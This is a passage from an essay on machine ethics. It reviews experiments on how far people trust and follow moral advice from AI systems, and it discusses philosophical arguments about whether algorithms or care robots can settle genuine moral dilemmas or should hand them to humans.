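In the Kent studies mentioned earlier, Myers and Everett tested trust in moral advisers with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two studies, with 1,008 and 1,030 people, each participant read two dilemmas and advice on each. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby to avoid being found. Half the participants believed the advisers were human, and half believed they were AI systems.

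People trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when the advice was the same. The standardised effects were 0.12 and 0.29, where Myers and Everett treat 0.3 as small to medium. People were also less willing to rely on the AI advisers in future, and blamed others more for following them. In the first study, both kinds of adviser lost trust when they advised killing someone as a means to saving others, but not when the death would be a side effect, much as the doctrine of double effect would suggest. In the second, both kinds lost trust when they gave utilitarian advice (an effect of 0.42).

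People put more trust in advisers who agreed with them about the dilemma, with effects between 0.48 and 0.63. A high trust rating may therefore mainly reflect the adviser's agreement with the participant.

Two smaller studies, of 189 and 377 people, looked at how an adviser's consistency affects trust. In the larger one, a man with a bomb offers to spare everyone in a company if an employee kills one colleague. One adviser always opposed the killing. Another opposed it to save five people but supported it to save about a thousand. A third changed its verdict when the employee was a woman instead of a man. People most trusted the adviser whose verdict never changed and least trusted the one swayed by gender. Explicit rules might therefore help people trust a machine, although an adviser that ignores the number of lives at stake is not obviously better.

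Other experiments hid the source of the advice. In a moral Turing test by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2024), 299 American adults compared moral judgements written by GPT-4 with those written by philosophy undergraduates, a modest standard. They rated GPT-4's reasoning as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When then told that a computer had written some of the judgements, they identified these more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the test in its usual form, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

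*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his New York Times column. The 187 participants were 100 members of the public, 69 business students, and 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Without knowing the source, they rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations). Those who had to choose preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it in 55.5% of cases, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

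The main study divided 642 other people into three groups.

| What participants saw | People | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | 219 | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the source of each | 211 | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without the sources | 212 | 53.7% |

Seeing the advice multiplied the odds of choosing AI by 2.62, and hiding the sources multiplied them by a further 1.38. The first figure is hard to interpret because the first group said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI, while the other two said which piece of advice was more useful. Somebody could prefer to consult a person and still find the AI's answer more useful, a problem Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The second and third groups answered the same question, and comparing them suggests that naming the source lowers the share of people choosing the AI by about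 seven percentage points.

The study also does not show that individuals changed their minds, because each group contained different people. On four dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after seeing its advice. In these cases, including one about moving unattended beach gear, Appiah gave a clear instruction, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. A care robot has to do something about the refused dose, so it cannot be abstract.

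These ratings don't show that the advice was right. Knowledge at Wharton reports Appiah's explanation that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". Such advice would please most readers, but it would be wrong whenever most of them are wrong. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4 and may write even more persuasively.

### Do people judge machines by different standards?

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues reported that people apply different moral norms to robots and humans. People blamed a robot less than a human for sacrificing one person to save several, perhaps because they expected robots to be utilitarian. If so, designers might have more freedom to build machines that make utilitarian choices.

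The Kent results partly support this. People were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice, and in the last study 48.5% picked the consistently utilitarian adviser as the one most likely to be an AI. In the second study, once Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending a killing reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers. There was no reliable difference of this kind in the first study.

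*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a larger and later study, found that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people excuse machines for utilitarian reasoning. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, since blaming a robot for what it does differs from trusting an adviser for what it recommends. But a company that expected the public to forgive a car's utilitarian decisions because it was a machine would be relying on an effect that may not exist.

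### Following advice without trusting it

The participants in the 12 countries moved their judgements towards the AI's advice even though they trusted it less. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, examined this gap between trust and influence in three experiments with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 online.

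In the first experiment, 189 people read advice they believed came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but both had the same influence on what they thought should be done.

In the second, 490 people talked with a chatbot before it advised them. Landes and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be useless for half of them. For example, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. People rated this chatbot's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with +38 for the other chatbot's. Both chatbots then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, and Landes and colleagues detected no difference in how far people followed it.

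The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons a chatbot gave for its advice, which was always to choose the selfish option. Good reasons were no more persuasive than repeating the facts of the case. Absurd reasons, such as a warning that laptops become sentient, moved people about seven points away from the selfish option on a 100-point scale. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that people accepted moral advice without reasons as readily as advice with them, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human adviser. Earlier experiments in *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) found that people trusted an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning facts about it that should have made them suspicious.

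These results cast doubt on one of the main safeguards. The Andersons and others want a human to stay involved in disputed cases because they assume the human will catch the machine's mistakes. A nurse would surely object if a care robot recommended overriding a patient's refusal for an absurd reason. But she might well accept a mistaken recommendation that sounded reasonable, even if she had seen the robot make mistakes before and said she did not trust it. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary cases, so trained staff may do better. A hospital could test this by including a few plausible but mistaken recommendations in a training exercise and counting how many the staff reject. It could also have nurses record their own judgement before they see the robot's.

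## Can any algorithm settle a genuine dilemma?

In a genuine dilemma, every option involves some wrong, so a nurse who reviews a robot's recommendation may have no better one to offer. Some philosophers doubt that any procedure could settle such a case, and others think machines are unfit to make any moral decisions. Some of these objections apply to every machine and others only to machines that follow explicit rules, but several apply equally to a person following a rulebook.

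### What remains after the choice

Bernard Williams's best-known example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. Bad weather holds the Greek fleet in port, and a prophet tells its commander, Agamemnon, that it can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. He kills her. Fives (2024) explains in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason* that Williams thought that when two moral demands conflict, the defeated one survives the decision, and regret is the proper response to it. Most modern moral philosophers hold instead that the weaker demand is cancelled, so a person who chooses correctly has nothing to feel guilty about.

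Williams and the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus used such feelings, known as moral residue, to argue that genuine dilemmas exist. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, sets out the argument in roughly this form:

1. A person can do A or B, but not both.
2. Whichever she does, it will be rational for her to reproach herself.
3. Self-reproach is rational only if she acted wrongly.
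4. Therefore she acts wrongly whichever she does.

If this is correct, a program that always labels one act "right" will misdescribe some cases.

Critics usually reject the third line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will regret the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Saying that Sartre's student should feel guilt, and not just regret, assumes that he did wrong, which the argument was supposed to prove. An apology does not prove wrongdoing either, since someone who rightly breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person she let down. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) adds that residue indicates a genuine dilemma only if it includes grounds for blame or guilt.

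The critics seem right that moral residue does not prove the existence of genuine dilemmas. In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) accepts that some conflicts have no solution but holds that an agent facing one does no wrong by picking either act. A designer who cannot tell whether Brink or Williams is right needs a robot that behaves acceptably either way.

Such a robot could choose an act without calling it right, record the duty it broke, and help to make amends. Suppose it notifies the doctor of a patient's dangerous refusal after he asked it not to. In the Andersons' style of scoring, notifying might score −2 on autonomy, which records the harm to the patient's autonomy. A utilitarian robot that compares totals of −0.95 and −1.00 has no such record, because each total combines all the effects into one number. With the separate scores, the robot can tell the patient that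 it went against his wishes and why, and ask the doctor to speak to him before she changes anything. *Engineering Moral Machines* (Fisher, List and colleagues) reports that researchers at a 2016 seminar wanted some machines, such as driverless cars, to carry "ethical black boxes" that store their moral decisions for later review. These boxes could also store the separate scores.

The record would include the −2 whether the robot was right to override the patient's autonomy or faced a genuine dilemma, so it cannot settle the philosophical question. But the patient deserves an explanation in either case.

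Marcus also thought that dilemmas give people a reason to plan ahead. A defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and be candid with the court. Marcus counted such rules as consistent because a lawyer could obey both in a world where clients never lied under oath, but this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. More usefully, as Greenspan explains, Marcus added a second-order principle that tells people to avoid situations where their duties conflict. A care home could follow it by asking every patient on admission when the robot may call a doctor. Greenspan is less convinced by Marcus's claim that an agent caught in a dilemma is guilty whatever he does, which seems implausible for a doctor who can save only one of two equally needy patients.

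The robot still feels no regret. Cholbi distinguishes the useful effects of self-reproach, such as making amends and reforming institutions, from its accuracy as a response to what happened. A machine can help with the effects, but an apology it generates expresses no remorse, so someone at the care home should apologise too. Cholbi proposes that people should deliberate as if every dilemma had an answer, without claiming to know that it does. This approach suits a program rather well. A robot designed this way would search until time ran out and then report that it had found no answer, not that none exists.

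This objection applies to people as well as machines. A doctor who follows a protocol and gives the patient no further thought also ignores the obligations left unmet by the decision.

### Judgement that no rulebook contains

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a broader objection in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) states it in three lines:

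1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the second premise to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part. In 1979 John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code was, cases would arise in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. In his view, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. For example, a patient's refusal to take his tablets is normally a reason for the robot to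 leave him alone. But he may have asked the robot yesterday to call the doctor if a fever made him refuse them, and then his refusal is a reason to call.

Defenders of principles can write exceptions into their rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing a ban on killing with a ban on killing except in self-defence. GenEth similarly adds clauses as ethicists supply awkward cases. McDowell argues that the amendments would never end. This is plausible for rules meant to cover a whole human life, but less so for MedEthEx, whose features allow only 18 cases. Its rules do not cover the judgement that a particular patient belongs in one of those 18.

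The first premise is weaker. In the mid-2000s the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die, without giving it any moral principles. According to Wallach's *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), the network learned from 22 simple cases. For example, Guarini labelled Jack killing Jill as permissible when innocent lives are saved, but impermissible when Jack makes a lot of money. The network then classified 38 further cases fairly well.

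Guarini's network could become biased for or against one sex unless its training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. It also could not produce a principle or rationale for its classifications, which Guarini thought more developed moral agents would need to do. Its sixty cases, all about two people, were a very small sample of moral situations. Today's language models also classify cases without a list of principles, but they cover a far wider range and can give reasons. Their verdicts can still change with the wording of a case, much as the network's could change with the killer's sex.

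In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini uses such networks to question Dancy's suggestion that they show how people could classify cases as particularism requires. He gives an important role to short "contributory" standards, such as "Saving innocent lives counts in an act's favour", in which a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. A system might therefore depend on something like principles that nobody wrote down.

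The argument from uncodifiability also seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. If it means that people could state the principles, the first premise is doubtful, because a network can classify cases without stated principles. If it means that some finite program could reproduce the judgements, the first premise is safe, because the network's numerical weights are themselves a code, but nobody has shown that human judgement is uncodifiable in this sense. Purves and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning and brain emulation might not need such a list, and that claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproved.

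Uncodifiability is therefore mainly an objection to explicit rules, including those in a hospital protocol that nurses must follow exactly. Switching to learning has other drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues point out that a trained system may be unable to explain why its actions are moral, and that formal proof is easier with explicit constraints.

### The right act without the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. They hold that people who kill in war must act for the right moral reasons. To act for a reason, an agent must be able to treat something as a reason, which requires attitudes like belief or desire. They think machines have no such attitudes, and conclude that there is always something wrong with letting machines make these decisions. They compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws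 of war but is unmoved by moral considerations. Many people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers, even if the soldiers behaved perfectly.

Philosophical Disquisitions tests this intuition with numbers. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, using the soldier would mean attacking 150 more wrong targets. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage could outweigh their objection, so the objection is a reason against using such machines but not an absolute ban.

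Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, separate doing the right thing from being responsible for it. On their view, a robot that calls the doctor in an emergency and can cite an acceptable principle has acted correctly and with justification, even if it lacks the free will and intentions that responsibility requires. Sison and Redín disagree because they think no behaviour is morally correct independently of the agent's intention. They contrast giving alms out of generosity with giving them for publicity. The motive matters a great deal when judging the giver, but it doesn't change how much food the recipient can buy with the money.

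Whether or not a machine has a mind, its designers have a practical need to know which considerations control its choices. Fisher and colleagues observe that rival moral theories can recommend the same acts for different reasons, and ask whether a machine needs to get only the "how" right or also the "why". Suppose two robots keep every refusal of a vitamin pill private, one because it is programmed to respect the patient's decision and the other because it is programmed to save the staff's time. They behave identically until the care home hires an extra nurse, when the second robot starts reporting every refusal.

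In its original form, the objection applies to every machine that lacks the relevant attitudes, however it was programmed. It also applies to a nurse who follows the rules only because she is afraid of losing her job.

### Does practical wisdom need a life?

Aristotle thought that acting well takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could, in principle, make the judgement calls that a practically wise person makes.

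Sison and Redín argue that no algorithm could settle a genuine dilemma. In their account, moral agents perform voluntary acts, which must originate in the agent's own desires and have a purpose the agent understands. A machine gets its goal from people and works out only the means, so it performs no voluntary acts and is not a moral agent. They classify what machines do as production, which people judge by the quality of the result, rather than action, which reflects on the agent's whole character. A bad person can still be good at chess, but moral goodness covers every part of a life.

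Human desires also come from outside, through genes and upbringing. Sison and Redín could reply that an adult can examine those desires and reject some of them, which a care robot with a fixed goal cannot do. This difference matters for whether the robot deserves to be called a moral agent, but much less for whether it responds well when a patient refuses a dose. Sison and Redín themselves say that people can judge machines as useful or not, and that AI could help humans make moral decisions by making information easier to share.

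Stenseke has tried to build some of what Aristotle described. His artificial virtuous agents have dispositions that stand in for virtues, and they adjust these through experience. A reward that represents flourishing, the aim of life in Aristotle's ethics, guides the learning. The agents learned to cooperate in a simulated tragedy of the commons, in which each agent gains by taking more than its share but all suffer if everyone does.

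The simulation shows that a program can have something that works like a character. It does not answer Sison and Redín's objection, because Stenseke chose the reward. It also provides little evidence about dilemmas, since a tragedy of the commons has a better outcome to find.

Character might settle a dilemma where duties cannot. When Agamemnon deliberates, he asks how he could become a deserter. Fives explains that for Williams, practical conclusions come from this kind of concern about who one is and how one will live with others, and obligations are only one input. A robot has no comparable stake in what it becomes. But Fives finds no compelling reason to assume that such concerns must decide the matter, and Agamemnon is a poor example in favor of letting them, since his fear of deserting helped lead him to kill his daughter.

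### Leaving judgement to machines

Even a machine that chose well might harm the people who relied on it. Moral judgement needs practice, and people who leave hard cases to machines get less of it. Their judgement may then decline, along with their ability to notice a machine's mistakes. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would be a problem only if such reliance became widespread, and only in some areas of life. They add that video games might help people relearn moral skills. Sison and Redín ask why anyone would limit beneficial machines to a few areas, and who would decide which. Their objection is a good one, because a care home that saves money with one robot has a reason to buy more.

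A related worry is moral deference, which means accepting a moral verdict because of its source. Relying on a machine for the time of high tide seems fine. It seems worse for Sartre's student to leave his mother on a machine's advice, even if the machine is usually right, because he might do the right thing without understanding why it is right. The same objection applies to obeying a priest or a rulebook, so it is an objection to moral deference in general. Machines may still make the problem worse, because one popular system can give the same advice to millions of people.

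Tassella and colleagues suggest an adviser that leaves more of the deliberation to people. It could work as an observer that detects a dilemma, an organiser that presents the relevant information, or an expert that suggests options. In their example, someone is about to start a washing machine while the power grid is under strain. The observer warns her that the extra demand may bring a coal plant into use, which she could not have known. She then weighs her convenience against the pollution herself. Tassella and colleagues compare the adviser to a pair of glasses, which improve eyesight but leave the wearer to choose what to look at. The comparison fits the observer best. People in experiments accepted moral advice without reasons as readily as advice with them, so an expert's suggestion might end the deliberation it was meant to support.

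### Passing the case to a person

If machines should not settle genuine dilemmas, they could hand them over to a person. This works well when someone is available and the delay does no harm, as when a patient refuses a drug that he can safely take tomorrow. Otherwise the result depends on what the machine does while it waits.

Suppose that, in cases that do have a right answer, a care robot would choose correctly 85% of the time and a doctor 95% of the time. If the doctor does not answer before the dose is due, the robot does nothing, which is right in 60% of cases. Let *q* be the probability that she answers in time. Handing over then leads to the right act with probability

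0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*)

This is higher than 85% only if *q* is above about 71%. On a night when the doctor answers half of her calls in time, the figure is 77.5%, and patients would do better if the robot decided alone. A better robot would wait as long as is safe and then follow its own judgement. On these figures, it would be right 90% of the time that night.

The calculation assumes that asking the doctor does no harm. But in the medicine case, asking her reveals the patient's refusal, which he may have wanted to keep private. The robot could first ask a pharmacist how dangerous it is to miss the dose, without naming the patient. It could also explain the risk to the patient and ask whether it may call the doctor. If he understands the risk and still says no, the robot has no neutral option, because calling overrides him and staying silent may let him come to harm.

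Sophie's case is harsher, because she would lose both children if she abstained. A driverless car half a second from a crash is in a similar position, because it will hit somebody before a person could reply. Sison and Redín's account of voluntary action helps locate responsibility in such cases. They describe someone who ignores the instructions and sits in the back of a self-driving car on a busy road. If the car crashes, the crash is indirectly voluntary, because it results from his free choice. By the same reasoning, a care home that programs its robot to wait for a doctor, knowing that none will answer at night, shares responsibility for what happens to the patient.

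A doctor who answers in time may face the same genuine dilemma as the robot, and she too will do wrong whatever she chooses. Handing the decision to her can still be worthwhile, because she can talk to the patient beforehand, take responsibility for her choice, and apologise sincerely.
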